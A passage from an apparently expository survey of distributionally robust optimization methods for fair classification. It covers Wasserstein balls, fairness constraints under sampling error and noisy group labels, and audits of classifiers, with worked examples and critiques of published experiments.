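| Minimax Pareto, with group labels | 85.3 / 81.2 | 88.3 / 78.7 | 66.4 / 63.9 | 92.9 / 91.6 |

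Blind Pareto Fairness, a label-free successor to Martinez and colleagues' method, learns individual weights but keeps every weight above a minimum. This prevents training from discarding most of the data, a serious problem for CVaR when the smallest group makes up only 3% to 9% of people.

Intrinsic reweighting came within 1.5 points of the method with group labels on every dataset and did slightly better than it on COMPAS. But Li and colleagues left ordinary training out of this comparison, so the gains over the older robust methods may partly recover accuracy that those methods had lost. They also measured fairness as the difference between overall accuracy and the worst group's accuracy. That difference can be small even when groups have very different rates of positive predictions, or when errors in one class offset errors in the other.

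## Wasserstein balls: moving samples, and where fairness has to be added

A chi-squared ball or CVaR can change how much each person in the data counts, but not their records. A Wasserstein ball lets the adversary change the records. For example, the adversary can push an applicant across a decision boundary by slightly lowering their recorded income. Training against such changes makes a model more robust to measurement error and to new people who are similar but not identical to those in the data. But the basic ball is defined without reference to groups, so a developer who wants parity between groups has to add it.

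### Moving data at a cost

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the lowest average cost of turning one into the other. Suppose three applicants have incomes of 20, 30 and 40 (in thousands of dollars), another three have incomes of 20, 35 and 45, and the cost of changing an income is the size of the change. The lowest-cost plan leaves the 20 alone, raises 30 to 35 and raises 40 to 45. The distance is this plan's average cost, (0 + 5 + 5)/3 ≈ 3.3. Raising 30 to 45 and lowering 40 to 35 would produce the same incomes at twice the cost.

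In symbols, the distance is

$$W(Q_1,Q_2)=\inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\,[c(z,z')]$$

where $c(z,z')$ is the cost of changing record $z$ into $z'$, and $\pi$ is a transport plan, which matches the mass of $Q_1$ to the mass of $Q_2$. A plan may split a record and move only part of its weight.

A Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho$ contains every distribution within distance $\rho$ of the training data. In the example, a radius of 3.4 includes the incomes 20, 35 and 45. It also includes 20, 30 and 50, because the adversary may use all the allowed movement on one person's income. Reweighting can produce neither set, since nobody in the original data earns 35, 45 or 50. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, prefer Wasserstein balls for this reason.

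When records also contain a group $a$ and a label $y$, the cost needs a price for changing those. Taskesen, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributionally Robust Approach to Fair Classification*, use

$$c\bigl((x,a,y),(x',a',y')\bigr)=\|x-x'\|+\kappa_A|a-a'|+\kappa_Y|y-y'|$$

They interpret $\kappa_A$, the penalty for switching someone's group, as how much the modeller trusts the recorded group. An infinite penalty means complete trust, so the adversary can change only the features.

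### For a linear model, the worst case is a norm penalty

With groups and labels fixed, the worst case for logistic regression is

$$\sup_{Q:\,W(Q,\hat P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell_\beta]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_\beta(x_i,y_i)+\rho\,\|\beta\|_*$$

$\beta$ holds the model's coefficients, and $\|\beta\|_*$ is the dual norm, the largest change in the score $\beta^\top x$ that moving the features by a distance of one can produce. If distance is measured in a straight line, the dual norm is the length of $\beta$. If the coefficients are 2 and −1, the length is $\sqrt5\approx2.24$, so a ball of radius 0.05 adds 0.11 to the average loss.

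The formula follows from Taskesen and colleagues' more general result when there is no fairness penalty. A short argument proves it for both the logistic loss and the hinge loss, $\max\{0,1-y\beta^\top x\}$ with labels of ±1, provided that features can take any value:

1. Changing the score by one changes either loss by at most one. Moving a record a distance $d$ therefore raises its loss by at most $d\,\|\beta\|_*$.
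2. The average distance is at most $\rho$, so the average loss rises by at most $\rho\,\|\beta\|_*$.
3. The adversary can get as close to this limit as it likes. It takes a tiny part of one record and moves it very far in the direction that makes the prediction most wrong. Far out in that direction, each extra unit of score error adds almost exactly one unit of loss, so hardly any of the budget is wasted.

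The third step works equally well with a record from any group, so groups do not appear in the formula. Two models with the same average loss and the same norm have the same worst case, even if one has equal group risks and the other has very unequal ones.

The norm penalty can still narrow gaps indirectly. The difference between two groups' mean scores is at most $\|\beta\|_*$ times the distance between their mean features, so smaller coefficients tend to bring the groups' scores together. But they also bring together the scores of applicants who would repay and those who would not. A developer who wants to target parity specifically has to include it in the loss, a constraint or the transport cost.

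### Equal opportunity in the loss

Taskesen and colleagues add a fairness penalty to the loss and take the worst case of the sum:

$$\min_\beta\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal B_\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell_\beta]+\eta\,\Bigl|\mathbb{E}_Q[\log h_\beta(X)\mid A=1,Y=1]-\mathbb{E}_Q[\log h_\beta(X)\mid A=0,Y=1]\Bigr|$$

$h_\beta(X)$ is the predicted probability of a positive label, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. True positive rates, like the error counts in FairDRO, give no useful gradient, so the penalty compares the groups' average log-probabilities. A qualified person's logistic loss is $-\log h_\beta(X)$, so the penalty is the gap between the groups' average losses within the positive class. FairDRO penalises the same kind of gap, but in every class.

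Without the ball, this penalty amounts to a small group-level uncertainty set. Adding $\eta$ times the gap moves a weight of $\eta$ from the better-served group's qualified members to the worse-served group's. For example, suppose qualified members of group A make up 40% of the data and those of group B make up 10%. With $\eta=0.05$, the objective is the larger of two weighted losses, one with weights of 0.35 on A's qualified members and 0.15 on B's, and the other with weights of 0.45 and 0.05.

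Taskesen and colleagues require $\eta$ to be at most the smaller of the two shares, here 0.10. Above that limit a weight could turn negative, and the problem might no longer be convex. As with the chi-squared ball, excluding negative weights also removes the incentive to level down.

The ball contains only distributions with the same share of each combination of group and label as the training data. A group's average is a total divided by the group's share, so fixing the shares makes the average linear in $Q$ and keeps the worst case tractable to compute. The ball therefore covers changes in people's features but not changes in the population mix, which are the only changes Group DRO covers.

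If groups and labels are fully trusted, the worst case is again a norm penalty, but the factor on $\rho\|\beta\|_*$ is now $1+\eta/p$, where $p$ is the share of qualified people in whichever group gains weight. In the example, the factor is 1.5 when group B gains weight and 1.125 when group A does. Moving a small group's records changes that group's average more, so the adversary has more effect with the same budget.

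When $\kappa_A$ is finite, the adversary can also switch group labels. With $\kappa_A=0.5$ and $\rho=0.05$, it can switch the labels of at most 10% of people. Because the group shares are fixed, every switch from A to B needs a matching one from B to A. The problem remains convex, and standard solvers can handle it. It has eight constraints for each training record, one for each of the four combinations of group and label in each of the two directions the gap can take.

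### What the ball added in experiments

Taskesen and colleagues trained models on only 150 examples from each of four datasets, with $\eta$ at half its limit and both switching penalties at 0.5. The models predicted whether a person had ever used heroin, had a high income (Adult), would commit a violent offence (COMPAS) or had an abnormal heart rhythm. The table gives accuracy in per cent, then the gap in true positive rates in percentage points. DOB+ is an existing method for training fair classifiers.

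| Dataset | Logistic regression | With penalty | With penalty and ball | DOB+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 78 / 8 | 78 / 8 | 78 / 3 | 78 / 10 |
| Adult | 80 / 8 | 80 / 6 | 79 / 6 | 78 / 8 |
| COMPAS | 65 / 25 | 65 / 24 | 58 / 11 | 58 / 12 |
| Heart rhythm | 63 / 17 | 62 / 12 | 61 / 7 | 61 / 8 |

On the drug and COMPAS data, the fairness penalty alone hardly changed the gap, and nearly all of the improvement came when the ball was added. But since the ball acts largely as a norm penalty, some of this improvement may reflect smaller coefficients. The comparison did not include the fairness penalty combined with an ordinary norm penalty, which would have separated the two effects.

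The COMPAS result is the clearest reason for doubt, because accuracy fell by seven points. Taskesen and colleagues chose the radius with the smallest log-probability gap among those that met an accuracy threshold, which they set much lower for COMPAS (73%) than for the other datasets (95% to 97%). They explain that nearly all COMPAS features are categorical, so reducing unfairness there lowers accuracy more.

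The lead over DOB+ is also uncertain, because the gaps had standard deviations of 4 to 9 points. In a second comparison, which tuned DOB+ as well, the gap on COMPAS was 15 points with the ball and 17 with DOB+, both at 60% accuracy. On the heart data the gaps were 9 and 11 points, but DOB+ was 3 points more accurate. Both comparisons drew test and training data from the same source, so the results concern learning from small samples rather than distribution shift.

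### The same limit for every record

Wang, Nguyen and Hanasusanto (2021), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification with Fairness Constraints*, impose equal opportunity as a constraint and use a different ball, of type infinity. Every record may move by up to $\rho$, but moving one record less does not let the adversary move another further. The distance is the largest change in the best plan instead of the average. For the incomes 20, 35 and 45 it is 5, and for 20, 30 and 50 it is 10.

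A linear classifier accepts a person when $w^\top x+b\ge0$, and the person's distance from the decision boundary is $|w^\top x+b|/\|w\|_*$. If groups and labels are fixed, the worst-case error is the share of people who are misclassified or lie within $\rho$ of the boundary.

The worst-case gap works similarly. Suppose a classifier accepts 30 of the 40 qualified people in group A and 5 of the 10 in group B, a gap of 25 percentage points. One rejected member of A is 0.1 from the decision boundary, and two accepted members of B are 0.2 and 0.5 from it. Everyone else whose crossing would widen the gap is at least 1 away. If each record can move by up to 0.25, the adversary can push the rejected member of A and the nearer member of B across the boundary. The acceptance rates become 77.5% and 40%, and the gap grows to 37.5 points.

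Wang and colleagues minimise the worst-case error while keeping the worst-case gap below a limit. They write this as a mixed-binary program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be 0 or 1:

- Each person has a variable that must be 1 if the adversary can turn the prediction into an error.
- Each qualified person has two more variables, one for each direction of the gap. When the gap favours A, for example, the variable must be 1 for a member of A whom the adversary can get accepted, and for a member of B whom it can get rejected.
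- The gap constraint adds the share of A that could be accepted to the share of B that could be rejected, and subtracts one. In the example, this is 0.775 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.375. The same constraint applies with the groups exchanged.

With 100 people, 50 of them qualified, the program has 200 binary variables. Wang and colleagues add a small safety margin $\varepsilon$ because solvers cannot handle the exact constraint. Any solution then satisfies the original limit for every distribution in the ball. They describe the method as the first approximation to guarantee an upper bound on the equal-opportunity gap in the training data.

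They also prove that some classifier satisfies the constraint even when the limit on the gap is zero. Their proof uses a classifier that accepts everybody, so it does not show that a useful classifier exists. Only the error term in the objective steers training away from such solutions.

### A faster version with weaker guarantees

Mixed-binary programs become slow as the dataset grows, so Wang and colleagues also offer a convex version based on the hinge loss. In the type-infinity ball, each person's worst-case hinge loss is

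$$\max\bigl\{0,\ 1-y(w^\top x+b)+\rho\|w\|_*\bigr\}$$

with labels of ±1. The norm is now inside the maximum. Let $\rho\|w\|_*=0.2$. A person on the correct side with a score of 0.9 has a loss of 0.1, which rises to 0.3. If the score is 2, the loss stays at zero. Under the ball with a shared budget, the average loss would rise by 0.2 wherever people's scores lay. The formula still contains no group, but a group with many people near the boundary bears more of the increase.

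The fairness constraint uses hinge losses too. Writing $s=w^\top x+b$ for the score, the unfairness measure is the larger of

$$\mathbb{E}_{A}[\max\{0,1+s\}]+\mathbb{E}_{B}[\max\{0,1-s\}]-1$$

and the same expression with the groups exchanged, where both averages are over qualified people. This is an upper bound on the true gap, but it isn't a useful one. Wang and colleagues prove that the measure is never below 1, while a gap between two rates can never exceed 1. Keeping the measure below 1.2, for instance, therefore guarantees nothing about the gap in acceptance rates.

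The constraint does keep the groups' mean scores close. Dropping the zeros from the maxima shows that the measure is at least $1+|m_A-m_B|$, where $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the mean scores of the qualified people in each group. Taking the worst case over the ball adds $2\rho\|w\|_*$ to this lower bound. If the limit is 1.2 and the radius is 0.1, the mean scores can differ by at most 0.2, and the norm of the coefficients can be at most 1. As in the model of Taskesen and colleagues, robustness makes the coefficients smaller.

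Another version allows for errors in the recorded groups and labels. A type-infinity ball sets no overall limit on switches, so if $\kappa_A$ is below the radius, the adversary could switch any number of people between groups, as long as the totals stayed the same. Wang and colleagues therefore cap the proportion of records whose group or label can change. They report that their methods improved fairness with a negligible loss of accuracy.

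### Auditing a finished classifier

A regulator might want to know how much the gap measured on test data depends on the particular people tested. To find out, Taskesen and colleagues compute the largest and smallest gaps over a Wasserstein ball around the test data. Since the classifier is fixed, they can use the actual equal-opportunity gap instead of the log-probability version.

With trusted groups and labels, the calculation is a knapsack problem, in which one fills a limited budget with the items that give the most value for their cost. Here an item is a person whom the adversary can push across the boundary. The value is the change in the gap, and the cost is the person's distance from the boundary. In the example with 100 people, a shared-budget ball of radius 0.008 allows a total movement of 0.8. The adversary makes the moves with the highest value per unit of distance until the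 budget runs out:

| Person moved | Distance | Change in gap | Change per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted member of B | 0.2 | +10 points | 50 |
| Rejected member of A | 0.1 | +2.5 points | 25 |
| Accepted member of B | 0.5 | +10 points | 20 |

These moves use up the budget and raise the gap from 25 to 47.5 points. To find the smallest gap, suppose two rejected members of B lie 0.3 and 0.5 from the boundary. Moving both across it also takes a total distance of 0.8 and lowers the gap to 5 points. Very small changes to the data can therefore lower the measured gap of 25 points to 5 or raise it to 47.5. Most of this range comes from group B, where one person changes the acceptance rate as much as four people do in group A.

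Taskesen and colleagues also outline a hypothesis test for whether a classifier is fair. It measures how far the test data are from the nearest distribution with no gap, and rejects fairness if that distance is too large to be due to chance. If two accepted members of A in the example lie 0.2 from the boundary, moving them as well closes the last 5 points of the gap. The total movement is then 1.2, and the distance is 0.012. The published description has the null and alternative hypotheses the wrong way round for this rejection rule. More importantly, it leaves the threshold to future work, so the test can't be used yet.

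### The 2025 audits

Ehyaei and colleagues extend the audit to demographic parity, equalised odds and other gaps between conditional rates. A classifier passes if its worst-case gap over the ball is at most $\varepsilon$. Their algorithm finds each person's distance from the decision boundary numerically, then solves the knapsack problem. Computing the distances numerically allows for curved boundaries, such as those of neural networks.

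They first examined how unstable ordinary fairness measurements are. For each of eight datasets, they repeatedly drew 1,000 people at random and measured the gap, 10,000 times in all. In one version they trained a new classifier on each sample, and in the other they used the same classifier throughout. The measured gaps varied widely in both versions, especially on HELOC, a dataset of home-equity loan applications.

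Much of this variation is probably sampling noise, as in the small subgroups used to test ROAD. If a sample of 1,000 contains 100 members of a minority and the classifier accepts half of each group, the standard error of the demographic parity gap is still about 5 percentage points.

In a second experiment, Ehyaei and colleagues trained 10,000 support vector machines on samples of 1,000 people from HELOC. For each, they compared the gap in its sample, the worst-case gap over a ball of radius 0.01, and the gap on the full dataset, which they treated as the true gap. The worst case was usually above the true gap, as intended. This alone is weak evidence that the bound is useful for an audit, because any sufficiently cautious bound would do the same. The size of the excess also matters.

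Their theory explains when an audit will be strict. In a type-infinity ball of radius $\delta$, a classifier is certain to pass if

$$\frac{P(\text{distance to boundary}<\delta)}{\min(p_0,p_1)}+|\text{measured gap}|\ \le\ \varepsilon$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the population shares of the groups compared. If 2% of people lie that close to the boundary, the first term is 4 points for two equal groups but 40 points if one group makes up only 5% of the population. The condition is stricter than necessary, because it counts everyone near the boundary as if they belonged to the smaller group. Still, certifying fairness to a small minority is inherently harder, since each of its members has more effect on the gap.

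Ehyaei and colleagues also study balls that limit the average squared distance. For small radii, the worst-case increase in the gap is much smaller when no one lies near the boundary. It is then roughly proportional to $\delta^2$, compared with $\delta^{2/3}$ when people lie right up to the boundary. At a radius of $\delta = 0.01$, these powers are 0.0001 and 0.046.

They also prove that, with enough data, the worst case computed from a sample has a chosen probability of being at least as large as the true gap. The required radius shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. The radius of a ball large enough to contain the true distribution shrinks much more slowly. With ten features, halving it takes about 1,000 times as much data.

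However, the guarantee has very large constants. The sample size must exceed $(\alpha/\delta)^2$, where $\alpha$ is more than 96 times a term that reflects the model's complexity and the confidence level. If that term were 1, a radius of $\delta = 0.01$ would require over 92 million people. So the theorem probably does not apply to the experiment with 1,000 people, and auditors would need another way to choose the radius.

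### Individual fairness through the transport cost

The transport cost is a third place to add fairness. Individual fairness requires a model to treat similar people similarly, and the cost function can define who is similar. If changing a feature that mainly reflects sex or race has a very low transport cost, the ball contains people who differ from the recorded ones mainly in that feature. A model with a low worst-case loss must then predict well for them too.

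The norm penalty shows how this works in a linear model. Suppose there are two features, and a unit change costs 1 in the first and $\kappa$ in the second, which is the sensitive one. The dual norm is then

$$\|\beta\|_*=\max\Bigl\{|\beta_1|,\ \frac{|\beta_2|}{\kappa}\Bigr\}$$

With coefficients of 1 and 0.5, the norm is 1 if $\kappa=1$ and 5 if $\kappa=0.1$. As $\kappa$ approaches zero, the penalty grows without limit unless $\beta_2=0$, so the model has to stop using the sensitive feature. The same holds for a direction that combines several features.

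In 2020, Mikhail Yurochkin and colleagues used this idea to train individually fair models. The sensitive directions can be learned from data, for example by training a model to predict the sensitive attribute and using its coefficients. Taskesen and colleagues note that this approach lacks a tractable convex form. A causal version, which the 2025 audit researchers have also worked on, bases similarity on a model of how the sensitive attribute affects other features, so a person counts as close to who they would have been with a different sex or race.

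Individual fairness need not produce group parity. If two groups differ in a feature that the distance metric weights heavily, such as years of experience, the model may use that feature and accept the groups at different rates. The groups' mean scores are guaranteed to match only if the difference between their mean features lies entirely along directions the metric ignores. Even then, the share of each group above a threshold can differ.

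### Distance between the groups' outputs

Some methods use the Wasserstein distance without a ball or adversary. They measure the distance between the groups' score distributions and try to reduce it. For example, if three members of group A have scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and three members of group B have scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, matching the scores in order gives a distance of (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1)/3 ≈ 0.17.

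For scores between 0 and 1, this distance equals the demographic parity gap averaged over all thresholds, so a distance of zero means parity at every threshold. In the example, the gap in acceptance rates is one third for thresholds between 0.2 and 0.6 and between 0.8 and 0.9, and zero elsewhere. The average is one third of 0.5, which is again about 0.17.

Here the distance compares one group's outputs with another's. In a Wasserstein ball, it compares the training data with data the model might later be applied to. Reducing the distance between outputs promotes parity on the current data but does not protect against changes in the data. A Wasserstein ball protects against such changes but does not require parity.

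## Keeping parity when group labels are wrong or the data shift

Developers often write parity directly into training, as a constraint or a penalty on the gap between groups. The adversary in DRO then searches for errors in the data that would break this requirement. Developers can only measure the gap between recorded groups in a sample from one place and time, but they need parity between the true groups among the people the model will serve. The Wasserstein methods of the previous section protect a constraint against small changes in people's features. Other uncertainty sets protect it against sampling error, wrong group labels and changes in the population.

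### Why a constraint met in training fails half the time

Suppose a lender limits the gap in approval rates to 5 points, and the most accurate model would exceed that limit. Narrowing the gap lowers accuracy, so training produces a model with a gap of exactly 5 points on the training data. The gap in the population differs from this by chance and is about as likely to be larger as smaller, so the model breaks the limit about half the time. *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* (Xue, Sun and Yurochkin, 2022) proves that the probability of breaking the limit approaches one half as the sample grows, provided that the limit constrains the model.

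The same problem affects the 80% rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, under which a minority group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the majority's. A firm whose model only just meets the rule on its training data has about an even chance of breaking it when the model is deployed.

The obvious remedy is a safety margin. Write the constraint as an average, $\frac1n\sum_i g_i\le 0$, where $g_i$ is person $i$'s contribution. Let $\bar g$ be the mean of these contributions and $\sigma_g$ their standard deviation. Requiring $\bar g+z\,\sigma_g/\sqrt n\le0$ with $z=1.64$ gives a 95% chance that the constraint holds in the population. But adding this margin directly can make a convex problem non-convex. Xue and colleagues therefore use a chi-squared ball around the training data:

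$$\sup_{Q:\ \chi^2(Q,\hat P)\le z^2/n}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[g]\ \le\ 0$$

By the variance formula for chi-squared balls, this worst case is $\bar g+z\,\sigma_g/\sqrt n$, with the same margin as before. It is convex whenever each person's contribution is convex, and computing it doesn't require a separate estimate of the variance.

If the lender's measured gap has a standard error of 1 point, the gap in the training data must be at most 3.4 points for 95% confidence. With four times as much data, the gap can be as large as 4.2 points. For 10,000 people, guarding against chance takes a radius of only about 0.0003, compared with the radius of 4 that protects every unknown group with a 20% share.

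The probability that every constraint holds falls as constraints are added. If independent constraints each hold with 95% probability, two both hold with about 90% probability, and ten all hold with only about 60%. The developer must therefore choose the radii jointly, using the estimated correlations between the constraints.

Xue and colleagues tested the method on income predictions from the Adult data, with limits of 1 to 5 points on the demographic parity gap between men and women. Over 100 repetitions, ordinary constrained training met the limit on test data about half the time. The robust versions met it about as often as intended at each of four confidence levels from 60% to 95%. The researchers report that 95% confidence raised the error rate by 2%. Since the error rates were all near 16%, this seems to be a relative increase, or about a third of a percentage point.

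### When the recorded groups are wrong

This margin depends on the group labels being right, but survey respondents may conceal their group, and developers may guess it from a photograph or postcode. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) examines how far parity between recorded groups can differ from parity between true groups.

Suppose group A has 80 members and group B has 20. The records wrongly place four members of B in A and four members of A in B. A model approves half of each recorded group, so the recorded gap in approval rates is zero. But the model may have approved all four members of A recorded in B and rejected all four members of B recorded in A. It would then have approved 6 of the 20 true members of B (30%) and 44 of the 80 true members of A (55%), a gap of 25 points.

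In general, let $P_j$ be the distribution of features and labels in true group $j$, and $\hat P_j$ the distribution in recorded group $j$. If the recorded group is as large as the true one,

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_j,\hat P_j)\ \le\ P(\hat G\ne j\mid G=j)$$

where $G$ is the true group, $\hat G$ the recorded one, and TV the total variation distance, the share of one distribution that would have to move to produce the other. The right-hand side is the mislabelling rate, 20% for B and 5% for A in the example. A group's true approval rate can differ from its recorded rate by at most this much. A developer can estimate the mislabelling rate from a small dataset that contains both the true and the recorded groups.

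Wang and colleagues then require the fairness constraint to hold for every distribution within that distance:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[\ell]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{Q_j:\ \mathrm{TV}(Q_j,\hat P_j)\le\gamma_j}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q_j}[h_\theta]\le 0\quad\text{for every group } j$$

Here $\gamma_j$ is the mislabelling rate, and $h_\theta$ measures the violation. For example, the average of $h_\theta$ may be the overall approval rate minus the group's rate, minus a tolerance $\alpha$. Any model that satisfies the robust constraint also satisfies the original constraint for the true groups.

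The guarantee can be very restrictive. For approval rates, the adversary can lower each group's rate by $\gamma_j$, so each recorded rate must be at least $\gamma_j-\alpha$ above the overall rate. The groups' rates cannot all be above the overall rate, because it is their weighted average. The constraint is therefore feasible only if the share of people recorded in the wrong group is at most the tolerance $\alpha$, or if the model approves nearly nobody or nearly everybody. With 8 of 100 people misrecorded, as in the example, the tolerance must be at least 8 points.

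### Soft group assignments

The second method of Wang and colleagues uses more detailed information, the probability $P(G=j\mid\hat G=k)$ for every pair of true and recorded groups. The adversary chooses weights $w(j\mid\hat y,y,k)$, the probability that someone with prediction $\hat y$, label $y$ and recorded group $k$ truly belongs to group $j$. Within each recorded group, the weights must average to the known probabilities:

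$$\sum_{\hat y,y}w(j\mid\hat y,y,k)\,P(\hat Y=\hat y,Y=y\mid\hat G=k)=P(G=j\mid\hat G=k)$$

In effect, the adversary chooses which people are recorded in the wrong group. It could still reach the 25-point gap in the example, but it can assign each person to a group at most once, whereas in the total variation ball it can give a single rejected applicant the weight of many. The method can also use knowledge about the direction of errors, for instance that respondents tend to hide membership of one group.

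For a fixed model, the adversary's problem is a linear program, but training is non-convex because the allowed weights depend on the model's predictions. One algorithm has a convergence guarantee but requires an exact solver for a non-convex problem. The practical version alternates between solving the linear program and taking a gradient step, and it has no such guarantee.

Wang and colleagues tested both methods with linear models and three groups in each dataset. On Adult, the groups were white, black and other, and no group's true positive rate could be more than 5 points below the overall rate. On data from 30,000 Taiwanese credit card clients, grouped by education, the constraints covered true and false positive rates, with a tolerance of 3 points. The researchers randomly reassigned 10% to 50% of people to a different group. Each cell of the table gives the error rate in per cent,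 then the worst violation for the true groups, in points beyond the tolerance. A negative violation means that the model satisfied the constraint.

| People in the wrong group | Adult, DRO | Adult, soft | Credit, DRO | Credit, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.2 / 0.2 | 14.8 / −4.8 | 20.6 / −0.6 | 18.2 / 0.0 |
| 20% | 20.0 / −4.5 | 15.7 / −4.8 | 20.9 / −0.8 | 18.2 / 0.4 |
| 30% | 21.6 / −4.4 | 15.8 / 0.2 | 21.2 / −0.6 | 19.8 / −2.5 |
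| 40% | 20.9 / −1.9 | 18.8 / −1.6 | 21.0 / −1.7 | 21.3 / −2.8 |
| 50% | 21.9 / −3.0 | 21.8 / 0.4 | 21.1 / −1.5 | 21.1 / −1.4 |

The few positive violations are within one standard error of zero. Training on the noisy groups alone kept the error rate low, but violations for the true groups grew as the noise increased.

Both robust methods therefore worked, but DRO greatly reduced accuracy. On Adult, a model that predicts a low income for everyone has an error of about 25%, and constrained training with the true groups reduced this to 14.6%. At 20% noise, DRO lost about half of that improvement. Yet the violation without any constraint was only 2.3 points on Adult and 2.6 on the credit data. Soft assignments lost much less accuracy at noise of up to 30%.

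The experiments do not quite match the theory. Random reassignment keeps the group sizes unchanged only if all three groups are equally large. At 10% noise, a group with 5% of the population keeps 4.5% and gains 4.75% from the others. More than half of its recorded members then belong to other groups, so the 10% mislabelling rate no longer bounds the distance. The noise was also far above the tolerances, so the exact DRO constraint should have left only near-trivial models. The error of 15.2% at 10% noise suggests that the training algorithm did not fully find the worst case.

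### How the methods compared with simpler ones

*When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes* (Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson, 2023) compared 14 classifiers. Two had no fairness requirement, seven were fair methods that treat the group labels as correct, and three were methods designed for noisy labels, including both of Wang and colleagues'. The other two, Hashimoto and colleagues' sample-level DRO and Lahoti and colleagues' ARL, used no group labels. The datasets covered public health insurance, employment, law school admission and hospital readmission. The researchers flipped the recorded sex of 10% to 90% of people, repeated each test ten times, and measured fairness with the true labels.

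Ghosh and colleagues recommend four methods: ARL, a method based on differential privacy, and two methods that use the labels as given. One of those two reweights the data before training, and the other enforces parity through a series of weighted classification problems. The four do not include any of the robust optimisation methods. Wang and colleagues' DRO method stayed fair as the noise rose, but its accuracy was poor. Wang and colleagues' soft assignments were inaccurate and unstable on all four datasets, and their fairness varied with the noise. Hashimoto and colleagues' method was inaccurate on two datasets.

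Random label errors mix the two recorded groups, which shrinks the recorded gap but does not remove it. This helps explain why methods that trust the labels coped with noise. Suppose two equally large groups have approval rates of 60% and 40%. If the records are wrong for a random 20% of people, the recorded rates are 56% and 44%, so the gap is 12 points instead of 20. A limit of 3 points on the recorded gap then keeps the true gap within 5, and a recorded gap of zero means a true gap of zero. This holds as long as the model does not use the recorded group as a feature. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier result of this kind for two groups.

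In the worst case, the label errors instead fall on exactly the people who make the gap largest. Guarding against this is reasonable when people conceal their group for reasons connected with the decision. When the errors are random, it reduces accuracy to gain protection that a tighter tolerance could provide.

The comparison also has weaknesses. Models without a fairness requirement were already roughly fair on the law school and hospital data, which probably made ARL and other methods look better than they are. At 90% noise, the recorded labels contain as much information as at 10%, but with the groups swapped, so the hardest tests are those near 50%. The fairness measure averages signed gaps, so a model whose true positive rate is 10 points higher for women and whose false positive rate is 10 points lower would score as perfectly fair.

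### Group DRO with uncertain membership

A developer can also use uncertain group labels without assuming the worst about them. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, replace each person's group label with probabilities. Their method, PG-DRO, minimises

$$\max_g\ \Bigl\{\frac{1}{\tilde n_g}\sum_i p_{ig}\,\ell_i+\frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_g}}\Bigr\},\qquad \tilde n_g=\sum_i p_{ig}$$

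where $p_{ig}$ is the estimated probability that example $i$ belongs to group $g$. If a bird's background is 60% likely to be land, the picture counts as 0.6 of an example in one group and 0.4 in another. The last term is Sagawa and colleagues' adjustment for small groups. When every probability is 0 or 1, the method reduces to Group DRO.

The probabilities come from a separate classifier trained on a small set with group labels. The table compares PG-DRO, which used group labels only for the validation data, with Group DRO, which used them for the training data as well.

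| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, Group DRO | Worst-group accuracy, PG-DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 90.7% | 91.0% |
| CelebA | 88.7% | 90.0% |
| MultiNLI | 77.5% | 78.9% |
| CivilComments | 69.1% | 73.6% |

Only the lead on CivilComments is clearly larger than the variation between runs. More usefully, PG-DRO needs far fewer labels. With 988 labelled photographs from CelebA, it still reached 89.4%.

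Ghosal and Li also ran Group DRO with each example assigned to the group that the same classifier rated most likely. Worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 88.6% on CelebA, 3.0 and 1.4 points lower than with probabilities. An experiment on artificial data shows why single assignments did worse. The classifier made most of its mistakes on the rare groups, and each misclassified example then counted at full weight in the wrong group. Worst-group accuracy in that experiment was 82.8% with single assignments and 90.8% with probabilities.

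PG-DRO treats the estimated group-membership probabilities as correct, so it offers no protection if they are biased. Like Group DRO, it minimises the worst-group loss, and it has no parity constraint.

### Fairness under every reweighting

Even with perfect group labels, a model can lose parity when the population changes. *Ensuring Fairness Beyond the Training Data* (Mandal, Deng and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from the COMPAS criminal records. An existing method produced a classifier with a demographic parity gap of at most 2 points. When the researchers reweighted the records, the gap rose to at least 20 points, although the distribution of each single feature hardly changed.

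They propose to minimise the worst-case loss while requiring parity under every weighting of the training data:

$$\min_h\ \max_w\ \sum_i w_i\,\ell(h(x_i,a_i),y_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{gap}_w(h)\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } w$$

The weights are nonnegative and add up to one, and $\mathrm{gap}_w$ is the gap between the groups' weighted rates.

The algorithm consists of two nested games. In the outer game, an adversary raises the weights of people the classifier predicts badly, and the learner responds with a new fair classifier. The learner finds that classifier through an inner game against a second adversary, which looks for the weighting with the largest gap. Fixing the groups' total weights makes the gap linear, as in Taskesen and colleagues' method, so the second adversary tries a grid of possible totals and solves a linear program for each. The learner then solves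 a classification problem that penalises some mistakes more than others.

Taken literally, the requirement is far too strong. If a classifier approves someone in group A and rejects someone in group B, the adversary can put half the weight on each of them, creating a gap of 100 percentage points. A deterministic classifier must therefore approve everybody or nobody. With random decisions, the approval chances of any two people from different groups can differ by at most $\varepsilon$, so the model has to ignore nearly all the features.

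The experiments were less extreme because Mandal and colleagues ran the inner game for only 5 or 10 rounds. Their guarantee needs a number of rounds proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, which is about 500,000 for 1,280 people and a 5-point limit. They also tested the models against much smaller changes, which kept the groups' shares the same and changed each person's weight by no more than a chosen fraction. On most of the four datasets, their model's gap grew more slowly than the gaps of three existing fair methods as this fraction increased. Accuracy on the original test data fell by up to 5–10%.

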